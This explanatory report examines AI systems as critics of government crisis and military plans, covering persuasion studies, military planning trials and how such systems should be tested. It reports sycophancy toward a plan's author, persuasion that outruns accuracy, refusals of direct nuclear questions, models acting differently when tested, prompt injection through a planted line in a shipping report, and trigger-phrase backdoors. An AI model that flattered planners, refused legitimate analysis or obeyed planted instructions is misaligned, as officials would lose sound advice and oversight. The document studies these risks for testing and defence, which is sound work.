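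The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. Many of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI was still more persuasive.

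The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when they were being misled. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were false.

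This makes persuasiveness dangerous in an adviser, because it adds as much force to a bad argument as to a good one. In the earlier example of an AI that reviewed 100 plans, leaders persuaded to drop every plan it warned about would avoid 14 disasters but abandon 24 sound plans. If nobody believed the AI, its correct warnings would prevent no disasters. It therefore needs to be persuasive enough that officials take its objections seriously but still check them.

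A word limit would help. A crisis group could ask for the three most serious objections in 50 words each, with the evidence for each, and request more detail only where an official wants it. But participants thought the AI's arguments were weaker and taught them less when it was limited to human length and speed, so the group would probably lose some useful information.

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues helps to explain why Maier's participants did not change their minds. It was also about giving to charity, but the researchers told the AI to raise money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Maier's AI was told only to advise on the decision. The sums and charities also differed, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference in results.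 Still, an official who controls the AI's instructions could tell it to persuade rather than advise, and colleagues reading its memo might not know about the instruction.

Most of the effect on opinions faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again, typically ten months later. This fading offers little protection in a crisis, where the group may act within hours of reading the memo. Officials may be harder to persuade than paid survey participants, since they know more and have colleagues who can contradict the AI. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller, but still present, among people who already knew more about the issue.

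### Sycophancy towards the plan's author

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when the facts do not justify it. One likely cause is training on people's ratings of a model's answers, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in Nature reporting that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

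*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SYCON Bench, a 2025 test of sycophancy that measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position when a user keeps pushing. The paper also summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which AI systems validated users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. Maier and colleagues object that most of the human answers in that study came from Reddit, an online forum where people expect to argue.

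Their own experiment is a fairer comparison, because the human advisers were ordinary participants with similar instructions. The AI affirmed what the user was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. The AI wrote about eight times as many words, which gave it more chances to affirm something. But it never openly challenged a user's choice, and human advisers did so in only 3 per cent of conversations, so neither would make a good critic without further instructions.

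When the researchers asked the AI directly how to divide the £97, it gave the whole sum to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Maier and colleagues think it was accommodating the user's point of view.

This is worrying when the user wrote the plan. A general who has spent two days on the escort plan will describe it favourably, mention the problems she has solved and ask whether she has missed anything. The AI may then suggest a few small improvements to a plan it would have called reckless if someone else had asked. She probably wouldn't notice, since participants in Maier's experiment who thought their adviser agreed with them also tended to see it as less manipulative. If she shows the answer to the group, her colleagues may mistake it for an independent review.

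Sycophancy also limits what single-question tests such as the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark can show. A model that recommends restraint when asked once may recommend tougher action after 20 minutes of talking with a minister who wants to strike.

An obvious remedy is to have someone else submit the plan without naming its author. Telling the AI never to give way would be a mistake, because it sometimes should. When the naval officer in the blockade example says the fishing harbour is too shallow for tankers, the AI should drop that option. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites work from the same year suggesting that suppressing sycophancy can make a model worse at updating its views rationally.

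Some tests of sycophancy could reward models for disagreeing with correct opinions. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gives models thousands of opinions followed by questions such as "Don't you agree?" and counts agreement as sycophancy whether or not the opinion is right, so a model could get a perfect score by contradicting everyone. The method in *From Preference Data to Personalization* is better for this purpose because it first marks whether each of the user's claims is valid.

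### Task, stakes and expertise

The findings conflict less once we account for the tasks people were given. People seem to resist advice when they can check the answer themselves or have already made up their minds. The cadets could look at the aircraft again, and Maier's participants already knew roughly how much they wanted to give. People are easier to persuade when an adviser supplies many facts that they cannot quickly check, as in the policy conversations. A crisis group would face both situations. Its naval officers would know whether a harbour was deep enough, but perhaps nobody would know how the mainland's leaders would react to an escort.

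The Israeli participants were most averse to AI when many civilians could die, which suggests that high stakes make people more wary of it, at least when it recommends force. Changing an answer in a policy survey has no consequences for the respondent, so Hackenburg's results may overstate how much an AI could change a minister's mind. His donation experiment used real money, but at most £1.

Expertise could protect officials from wrong advice, as it may have protected the cadets, but someone who knows the subject may not know where an AI tends to fail. A diplomat with 30 years' experience of the mainland may dismiss a correct objection about its leaders, then accept a false claim about tanker insurance, which she knows nothing about. A group could reduce both errors by giving each objection to the member best able to judge it and asking for a reason if that member rejects it.

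No experiment has varied task, stakes and expertise together, and the existing studies also differed in their models, participants and instructions, so this explanation is plausible but not established. It suggests that a single measure of officials' trust in AI would be of little use, because the same official could trust AI too much on one question and too little on another.

### From targets to strategy

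Targeting experiments leave out much of what makes strategic advice difficult. Participants can often check whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, but nobody can look up whether a blockade will end in war, so even a perfectly attentive leader cannot always know when to overrule the AI. Ministers have also often spent days defending a plan to colleagues, while an officer judging a proposed target usually has not. The ministers' stake in the plan may affect how they respond to criticism more than the fact that it comes from an AI.

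Explanations may not carry over well either. Three pieces of source data can support the claim that a building is an arms store, but they can't establish that an adversary will back down. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that the more creative an AI's strategy is, the harder it will be for commanders to understand. That is a greater problem for a system that proposes a whole strategy than for one that points out a missing step in a human plan.

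Research on senior officers has not yet filled the gap. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in what he calls strategic-level decision-making. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.68 when humans and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. The prospect of the highest civilian death toll reduced trust more than any other factor. But the scenarios described a new military technology used in a large war for tasks such as strikes and intelligence collection, and the officers received no advice to follow or reject. Lushenko suggests that later surveys use scenarios explicitly about deterrence or ending a war.

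In a more relevant experiment, experienced officials would write a plan and then receive an objection to it. Some objections would be sound and others false, and each would be labelled at random as coming from an AI or a human aide. Researchers could then measure how often officials kept a flawed plan or abandoned a sound one, and whether the label made a difference.

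## Military planning trials and tools in use

Armed forces have tested AI planning tools on working officers, who know the job better than students or online volunteers. But most of these trials are about how to carry out an order, whereas a crisis group has to decide what order to give.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

In September 2025 the US Air Force held DASH-3 in Las Vegas, the third in a series of experiments on planning with AI. Six companies and one of the Air Force's software teams supplied the tools, according to the official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problem. Some were routine, such as planning an air strike or finding a new base for aircraft. Others were less familiar, such as investigating an odd electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship.

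The Air Force then judged whether each course of action was viable and tactically valid. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) explain that this roughly means the plan could work with the fuel and forces available. The best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them passed. The humans took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of theirs passed.

The trial's conditions were hard on the human planners. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, whose office led the trial, says it deliberately took people outside their normal training and gave them one hour. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Because the trial was unclassified, they worked without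 their usual networks and data. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of them, but the best software did not.

The company behind the best tool had also standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written material for its software. In a real crisis, someone would have to do that work before the AI could produce a plan in under a minute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined two military planning processes and found that getting the data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the data is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

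The Air Force reported only the best tool's score, which overstates how well the AI tools did overall. If six equally good tools each had an 80 per cent chance of producing a valid plan, and the Air Force judged 20 plans from each, the top tool would score about 91 per cent on average through luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 per cent, but a headquarters that bought one of the other tools might get much worse plans. An officer who took part called some of the AI's output "about 80% solutions", so people still had work to do on it.

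The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays themselves. This matters because AI tools had made weather-related errors in an earlier trial, DASH-2. In that trial, the tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather. A general on the project said they occurred because developers had only two weeks to build the tools.

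*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the U.S. Air Force's official account of DASH-2, reports that the software was as accurate as the humans. Both accounts can be right, since human planners make mistakes too. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. In one case, adjusting a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. If 70 per cent of 300 plans are valid, 90 are invalid, and no staff could read all 300 to find them.

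In DASH-3, only 48 per cent of the plans that trained people wrote under pressure passed the Air Force's check, which may be the most interesting result for an AI challenger. Software with the whole briefing pack in memory might have caught many of the flaws in the rest, but the published accounts describe the tools writing plans, not checking the humans' plans.

In a follow-up in May 2026, people again criticised the software rather than the other way round. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes operators looking for faults in the tools' logic while developers sat behind them and made changes. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. Some of that gain may have come from the team's practice during the week.

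### From air operations to national strategy

The drifting ship in DASH-3 resembles the disabled destroyer in the George Mason game, but the DASH-3 planners received their commander's aims in the briefing pack. They had to protect the ship, and evaluators could check whether their plan was workable. A crisis group has to set the aims itself, so the George Mason committee had to decide what it wanted from China, how much force to threaten, and what to do if the threat failed.

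In the blockade example, a tool like those in DASH-3 could work out how many escorts the ally needs and when each ship must refuel. But it would take the decision to send escorts as given, so it could produce a valid plan for a policy that starts a war. Even for a military operation, drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

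In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says that future Air Force experiments will use ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and there is "no perfect answer". Such problems would be more like those a crisis group faces, but evaluators could not score the answers just by checking facts such as whether the aircraft had enough fuel.

### COA-GPT and Thunderforge

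The US Army's experimental planner, COA-GPT, gives a large language model a mission, a description of the terrain, a list of forces and some military doctrine. The model writes courses of action, and the commander chooses one and asks for changes. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, using GPT-4 models that are now obsolete. Its forces had to cross a river by four bridges and destroy a slightly larger enemy that mostly stayed in fixed positions. After human feedback, the best version scored 3.4 per cent below an expert player. COA-GPT also lost more units than the expert, perhaps because it gave each unit one order at the start while the expert could react throughout.

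People did much of the planning through their feedback. In one comment, the model was told to send only the scout unit to a particular bridge, split the other ground forces into two groups, and attack both enemy artillery units. The experiment therefore tested how well a model follows a person's criticism, whereas an AI challenger's job is to criticize a person's plan. COA-GPT also ran its finished plans through the game to score them. A staff could presumably test its own plan this way, but Goecks and Waytowich did not try this.

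COA-GPT was still experimental in July 2026, when the Army included it in a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes the tool as a way to generate and compare options, and does not mention using it to critique human plans.

Thunderforge is closer to an AI challenger, at least in its design. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, chose Scale AI to lead the project. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) names the Indo-Pacific and European commands as the first users. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the Pentagon wanted software that could draft plans and orders, wargame courses of action, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks.

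Thunderforge is also meant to criticise human-written plans. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* quotes a report in IEEE Spectrum that several AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps by themselves, would examine a war plan across different military domains and flag weaknesses the planners missed. Indo-Pacific Command tested some of Thunderforge's functions in an exercise in June 2025. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) quotes an official at the command saying that it was using online AI tools for the first time. Neither article gives an example of a weakness the agents found.

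In January 2026, Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, on Scale AI's blog, that agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight and stress-test a plan's assumptions. By October, the company was advertising results in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which credits its agents with cutting planning time by 36 per cent and cites results from both commands.

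*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense item about Scale AI's eBook, applies the 36 per cent figure more narrowly, to mission analysis, in which planners work out what an order requires before they draft options. It adds that "a leading defense research organization" compared the teams with control groups and found their work at least as good. A comparison with control groups is the right kind of test, but the summary does not name the organisation, give the number of teams or explain how anyone judged quality. Until someone publishes those details, the figure is a vendor's claim. It also concerns only speed, and a team can finish sooner without finding more of the flaws in its plan.

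According to that account, planners at both commands were using Thunderforge's technology in late 2026. The argument for using it as a critic is still based on descriptions of what it is supposed to do.

The Pentagon has also launched Agent Network, a system that scans intelligence and operational data and gives commanders options within seconds. Richards and Arrington date the launch to June 2026 and say that people still choose the targets. The Pentagon had set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that the Pentagon missed the deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status.

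### Campaign planning in Japan

The best account of AI exposing weaknesses in planning above the tactical level comes from US Forces Japan, although people did most of the criticising. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) describes how he and other planners used Anthropic's Claude and other models while writing a real campaign plan. The headquarters prepares forces for war, manages the alliance with Japan, carries out policy and conducts diplomacy, often all at once.

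The planners asked the models for a statement of the headquarters' purpose that would organise all this work. Each answer was tidy and defensible but failed in a different way, usually by treating one role as secondary to another. Since a new version took little effort, the planners could compare several and work out why each failed. They finally advised the commander to keep three separate roles rather than force the work into a single purpose.

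A crisis group could use this method in the blockade example by asking for one plan that treats the crisis as a shipping problem, another that treats it as a test of the alliance, and a third that puts avoiding war first. The first might rely on insurance and the second on escorts, and officials would see what they would give up by choosing each plan.

Denzel also warns that models make balanced, orderly plans so easily that a staff may present one before anyone has decided what matters most. He has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as a substitute for a decision. His evidence is his own experience as a participant, with no comparison group, but he favours using AI in planning and so had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

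US Space Command tried a similar approach in November 2025, when four teams used AI tools to generate campaign options from different perspectives. Oxford (2026) says in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* that the tools also helped the teams test assumptions, but gives no example of an assumption that failed.

### AI in the Iran war

The United States joined Israel in attacking Iran in February 2026. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* cites a Washington Post report that this was the first time Claude had been used in major war operations. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data platform, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

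In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting times from days to seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said in a statement quoted by CSET that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The quoted statement covers who approves a strike, but not how much time that person had to question the AI's suggestion.

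AI also helped with transport. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that data specialists at US Transportation Command built about 33 applications in the first two weeks. One summarized the previous day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take a small team. Another picked out State Department cables that could affect the command, such as those about access to bases or permission to fly over a country.

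The cable reader is the tool closest to a crisis group's work, because it selects the political information that a senior adviser sees. If it left out an ambassador's warning, the effect would be much the same as when Rusk failed to pass on his officials' objections in 1961. Vincent does not report how often the tool missed an important cable.

Palantir has also demonstrated AI proposing military options. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes an analyst asking how to respond to what may be an enemy armoured battalion. The options include an air strike, long-range artillery and a ground team. This was a sales demonstration, and it does not show that commanders chose between such options in Iran.

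None of these accounts describes anyone using AI to decide whether to attack Iran or to look for flaws in the war plan, though officials may have done so in secret. Stanley says that Maven gives everyone from front-line operators to the president a shared picture of the war, but a president can look at that picture without hearing any objections to his strategy.

The war also showed that a government can fall out with its AI supplier. NDTV reports that Anthropic refused in late February to give the government unrestricted use of Claude, and that the Pentagon later labelled the company's products a "supply-chain risk". War on the Rocks reports that on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies authorised to supply frontier AI on its most secret networks from one to eight. A crisis group could therefore test one model and end up using another in a crisis.

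### Leaders' chatbots and a memo on Iran

Some leaders already consult ordinary chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used AI services, including ChatGPT, for a second opinion. He said he asked what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite, which is close to what an AI challenger would do. After critics objected, his spokesman said he did not enter security-sensitive information. That precaution is sensible, but in a crisis the chatbot would lack many of the relevant facts. Neither Kristersson's remarks nor the story about Trump and Grok shows that a chatbot's answer changed a decision.

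In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Tufts University professor Alex de Waal describes testing what advice Trump might have received from an AI about Iran. He asked Claude to write a memo from the national security advisor to the president, using only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. The memo was to cover the possible outcomes and risks, including how Iran would retaliate, of joining Israel in an attack that began by killing Iran's supreme leader.

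Claude wrote the memo in about four minutes. The memo predicted that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz, activate allied armed groups, and strike facilities belonging to the United States and its Gulf partners. It gave a 10 to 15 per cent chance of a rapid political collapse in Iran, 40 to 50 per cent of a prolonged regional war, and 35 to 45 per cent of a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners. It rated a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, as very unlikely.

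The memo also pointed out that Israel and the United States might disagree about targets and how the war should end. It suggested that they agree before the operation on whose target list would take precedence. It ended with alternatives, including sabotage, sanctions and stronger security commitments to Israel. A crisis group could have used all of this, and the point about target lists is specific enough to act on.

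De Waal wrote the question after the attack, so hindsight could have influenced the result. In it, De Waal named Israel as the partner and the killing of the supreme leader as the first move, and asked about retaliation. An official who had asked only how to deal with Iran might have received a list of ten policies with one line about the Strait. De Waal also asked about the risks of attacking but not for the best case for it, which made a pessimistic memo more likely.

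The choice of sources is harder to check. De Waal confirmed that everything Claude cited dated from 26 February or earlier, but hindsight could still have influenced which sources it chose. Analysts had made many predictions before the war. If Claude searched the web afterwards, the search engine may have favoured articles whose predictions had come true, because more people were linking to them. Claude could also have read later articles and cited only earlier ones. If this version of Claude was trained on data from after the attack, it might have used its knowledge of the outcome despite de Waal's instruction.

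Claude could predict without hindsight that Iran would close the Strait, because the US military had rehearsed this scenario for years. The memo's value would have been in putting a familiar warning in front of the president. Stanley reports that Iran also attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which fits Claude's prediction of strikes on Gulf partners. The probabilities are much harder to judge, because a war can be both prolonged and good for hardliners, and people could disagree about whether a 38-day bombing campaign counts as prolonged.

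De Waal did not ask for a similar memo about an operation that went well. He could have used the same prompt for the capture of Maduro, with sources from before January 2026. If Claude had also predicted severe and irreversible consequences for that operation, its warning about Iran would have been of little use to the president in judging whether this particular attack was a mistake.

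## What must be verified before leaders rely on an AI challenger

No armed force seems to have published figures on how often its AI tools find real flaws in human plans, so a government that wants an AI challenger will have to do its own testing. It needs evidence about the system's sources, consistency of advice, calibration, independence from the plan's authors, protection from tampering, and records. It also needs to see how the crisis group uses the system in rehearsal.

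### Sources that someone can follow

A chatbot's false claim about a Chinese ship's cargo, which nobody traced to its sources, nearly led US forces to board the ship during the Iran war. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, citing CNN, reports that a special operations analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot reached its conclusion by combining public information with secret signals intelligence. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for an intelligence report.

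According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate. Officials later looked at it more closely, found that AI had produced its contents, and stopped the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

Requiring a citation for every claim might not have prevented this, because the intelligence about the manifest existed but the conclusion drawn from it was false. Somebody has to open the source and check whether it supports the claim. A government can test the AI in advance by drawing claims at random from its memos and giving each one, with its citation, to an official who hasn't read the rest of the memo. Some of the questions given to the AI during testing should have no answer in the file, to see whether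 it invents one.

This test would not expose a forged document that the AI quoted accurately. It would also miss anything the AI left out, unless the testers had put a decisive document in the file and then checked whether the memo mentioned it.

### Stable advice

Models often change their advice when asked the same question again. In the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, all five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues attribute a tendency to a model only if it persists through changes that should not affect the answer, such as repeating the question or shuffling the options.

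Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) shows how to isolate the effect of one such change, the language of the question. The model advises a fictional state competing with a rival for a resource. In each round, both states choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Touchent wrote nine rounds of rising tension in advance and left only the tenth to the model, so the history was the same in every language. A crisis group could copy this design with its own scenarios.

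Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. A challenger that won't discuss an option the president is considering has also failed, so testers should count refusals.

An AI challenger writes prose, which makes its answers harder to compare than numbers from 0 to 10. Testers could list the plan's assumptions beforehand and record which ones the AI challenges in each run. If an objection appears in one run out of ten, a group that asks five times will miss it 59 per cent of the time. The group would need 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Running the model 29 times is easy, but someone then has to sort the answers.

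A model that gives stable answers may be repeating the same mistake. It may also answer differently in a test than in real use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises this problem for judgements about war. Testers can reduce the risk by using realistic files and not telling the model it is being tested, though they can't be sure it hasn't recognised the test.

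### Calibration and how to report it

Checking calibration takes many questions. Suppose an AI has given 100 unrelated events a 10 per cent chance each. If it is perfectly calibrated, between 5 and 16 of them will happen about 95 per cent of the time. But if such events happen 15 per cent of the time, the count will still fall within that range in about two tests out of three, so the test would often pass an AI that understated a danger by a third. Passing a test on elections and oil prices also wouldn't show whether the AI is well calibrated on blockades.

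Officials also have to understand the probabilities. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports intelligence assessment at the centre of the British government, commissioned the work with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The researchers spent seven months gathering evidence from assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and other departments, according to *Centre for Emerging Technology & Security publish report on AI* (Tsolova, 2024). They wanted to know how to present AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision-makers while keeping the rigour and transparency of ordinary assessments.

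An AI challenger adds a second kind of uncertainty. When it estimates a 30 per cent chance of gunfire, a minister also needs to know how far to trust its estimates on this kind of question. The number alone doesn't show that, so the memo could add that the system has no track record on naval standoffs.

It is not yet known whether that warning would change anyone's mind. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory notes that it remains unclear how analysts use a model's statements of uncertainty, or how those statements affect their trust. A government could test this by giving officials the same estimate with and without the warning and comparing their decisions.

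### Independence from the plan's authors

Like an agency that owns the AI system, the people who wrote a plan can unintentionally weaken the AI's criticism of it, for example by leaving the insurers out of the file they give the AI.

To test for this, a second staff could prepare its own file on the same crisis. The testers would run the AI on both files and compare its objections. If the insurers appear only in the objections based on the second file, the planners' choice of documents limited the critique. The comparison won't expose a belief that both staffs share, such as the CIA's assumption in 1961 that Castro could not put down an uprising.

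Different models may also share beliefs. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture". They argue that relying on shared models reduces the variety of human thinking that would let someone notice what the models miss and, combined with automation bias, weakens the intuition commanders develop through practice.

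Testers can measure how much two models' mistakes overlap. If each model misses 20 of 100 planted flaws and their errors are independent, about four flaws will escape both. If 15 escape both, the second model catches only five of the flaws the first one missed, so it adds very little protection for the government's money.

### Tampering and records

An adversary who knew that a crisis group consulted an AI would have good reason to interfere with it. The adversary could plant false reports where the AI would find them, or hide instructions to the AI inside an ordinary document. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, expects adversaries to use fake audio, fake video and tailored disinformation to distort leaders' judgement (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). An AI that reads thousands of documents gives them more opportunities to do so.

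A red team can attack the working system before a crisis. For example, it could add a sentence to a shipping report telling the AI to call the escort plan sound, then see whether the memo changes and whether anyone notices. Operators can also compute a hash of the approved model and its instructions, which is a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if someone alters even one letter. If the hash still matches during a crisis, that is strong evidence that nobody has changed the files since approval.

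The approved files may still be unsafe. Someone could have trained the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and a red team that didn't know the phrase would probably find nothing.

Full records protect against a different kind of manipulation. If the staff save only the final memo, an official can run the AI 20 times and file the mildest answer. A full record would include the model's version and instructions, the documents it read, every question and answer, and what the group did about each objection.

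To test the record of an exercise, someone who wasn't there could use it a month later to try to work out why the group dropped a particular objection. If they can't, an inquiry into a real crisis couldn't either. Even a full record would miss corridor conversations or a minister's private use of a chatbot. It also might not show whether the AI changed the decision, since officials can credit the AI with a choice they had already made.

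### Rehearsal by the people who will use it

Testing the software alone can't show what a tired minister will do with its memo, so the crisis group has to rehearse with the AI and the officials who type the questions. Organisers could plant a fatal flaw in some plans and leave others sound but add a false objection to the AI's memo on them. They would count a failure whenever the group missed a planted flaw or dropped a sound plan because of a false objection.

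Suppose a group completes 60 independent rehearsals without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives a p of 4.9 per cent, so the organisers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. A group with a true failure rate of one in 50 would still complete all 60 rehearsals without a failure about 30 per cent of the time.

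At a 5 per cent failure rate, a group that made 20 decisions with the AI during a long crisis would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure. The group would need 299 rehearsals without a failure, more than one every working day for a year, to bring the upper limit down to 1 per cent. A single failure in the original 60 rehearsals would raise the limit to 7.7 per cent.

These figures assume that the rehearsals are independent. If the group rehearses six crises ten times each, and all ten rehearsals of a crisis always succeed or fail together, the organisers have only six independent tests. Six successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent. League and Dawson, in War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, write that uncontrolled variables and small numbers of runs are the norm in wargaming because resources are limited.

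The group could also fail more often in a real crisis, because nobody in a rehearsal fears that a mistake will start a war.

### Riedl and Matlin's demand for a safety case

A safety case brings all this evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The method was first formally introduced in the United Kingdom and has spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers are supposed to begin the document when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system.

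*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Riedl and Matlin, 2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. The paper focuses on open-ended games, where a model may play the states, write the story, judge what happens and summarise the lessons. In such a game, a model's text determines both what a state attempts and whether the attempt works.

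They name five failure modes. If officials asked an AI challenger to test the escort plan in a simulation, the failures might look like this:

- Decision laundering: officials who already favour escorts run the game until the escorts succeed, then present the result as independent analysis.
- Adjudication opacity: the model rules that the frigate turns away, and nobody can find out why.
- Role collapse: the model playing the mainland's president begins to reason like an adviser to the ally.
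- Escalation-through-adjudication: none of the players wants a battle, but the model judging the game rules that a warning shot has sunk a tanker.
- Failure of strategic imagination: the game explores escorts, strikes and sanctions but never considers neutral inspectors.

Human wargames have had similar problems. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) cites Downes-Martin's argument that the people who judge a game are dominant players, although designers treat them as impartial. He wants analysts to study the judges' behaviour as closely as the players'. The paper also cites a warning from a Military Operations Research Society working group about games that look sound but mislead the leaders who rely on them. Shrivastava and colleagues cite a 1979 argument by Brewer and Blair that computer simulations of crisis decisions may also mislead policymakers, because they can't capture the real complexity.

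For AI agents that influence decisions, which would include an AI challenger, Riedl and Matlin would for now use open-ended wargames only for stress-testing. A game can expose a failure, but they say a game is not a safety case and ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety either. The rehearsal arithmetic supports them, since an AI could get through 60 games without failing and still have a substantial failure rate.

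Writing the safety case would be difficult because nobody knows the right answer to most crises. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats this problem as a distinctive feature of AI safety cases and recommends comparing the system with a clearly defined baseline. Its example is an AI that evaluates bids for government contracts. For an AI challenger, the baseline could be the same kind of crisis group with a human red team instead of the AI.

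The main claim might be that, when a crisis group has at least an hour and uses one particular model to criticise conventional military plans, it leaves no more fatal flaws in them than it would with a human red team. Results on sources, stability and the other requirements would support that claim. If the government changed the model or wanted to use it on nuclear plans, it would have to revise the argument and test again.

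Leaders also have to understand what they are accepting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses the example of an AI coding agent to suggest questions for the person who approves a safety case. These include which claims could be removed without changing the decision, and what the person might have misjudged if the decision proved unsafe six months later. A national security advisor who cannot answer the second question is probably relying on the technical staff's word.

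### Whether human checking is enough

One could reply to Riedl and Matlin that an AI challenger should need less proof than a system that chooses a response itself, because the challenger decides nothing and people check its ideas.

The reply works well when the AI proposes options. If it suggests unloading tankers at a fishing harbour that is too shallow, a naval officer can reject the idea and lose only a minute. A government doesn't need a full safety case for an AI whose suggestions it can easily ignore.

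Whether leaders can rely on the factual claims in an AI's memo depends on how well officials check them. Suppose a memo contains 15 factual claims and each has a 2 per cent chance of being false. About 26 per cent of such memos will contain at least one false claim. If officials catch nine false claims in ten, about 3 per cent of memos will still contain one after checking. If they are tired and catch only half, about 14 per cent will. A government that relies on human checking therefore needs to measure how many false claims its checkers catch. People caught the error about the Chinese ship, but only after military aircraft were in the air.

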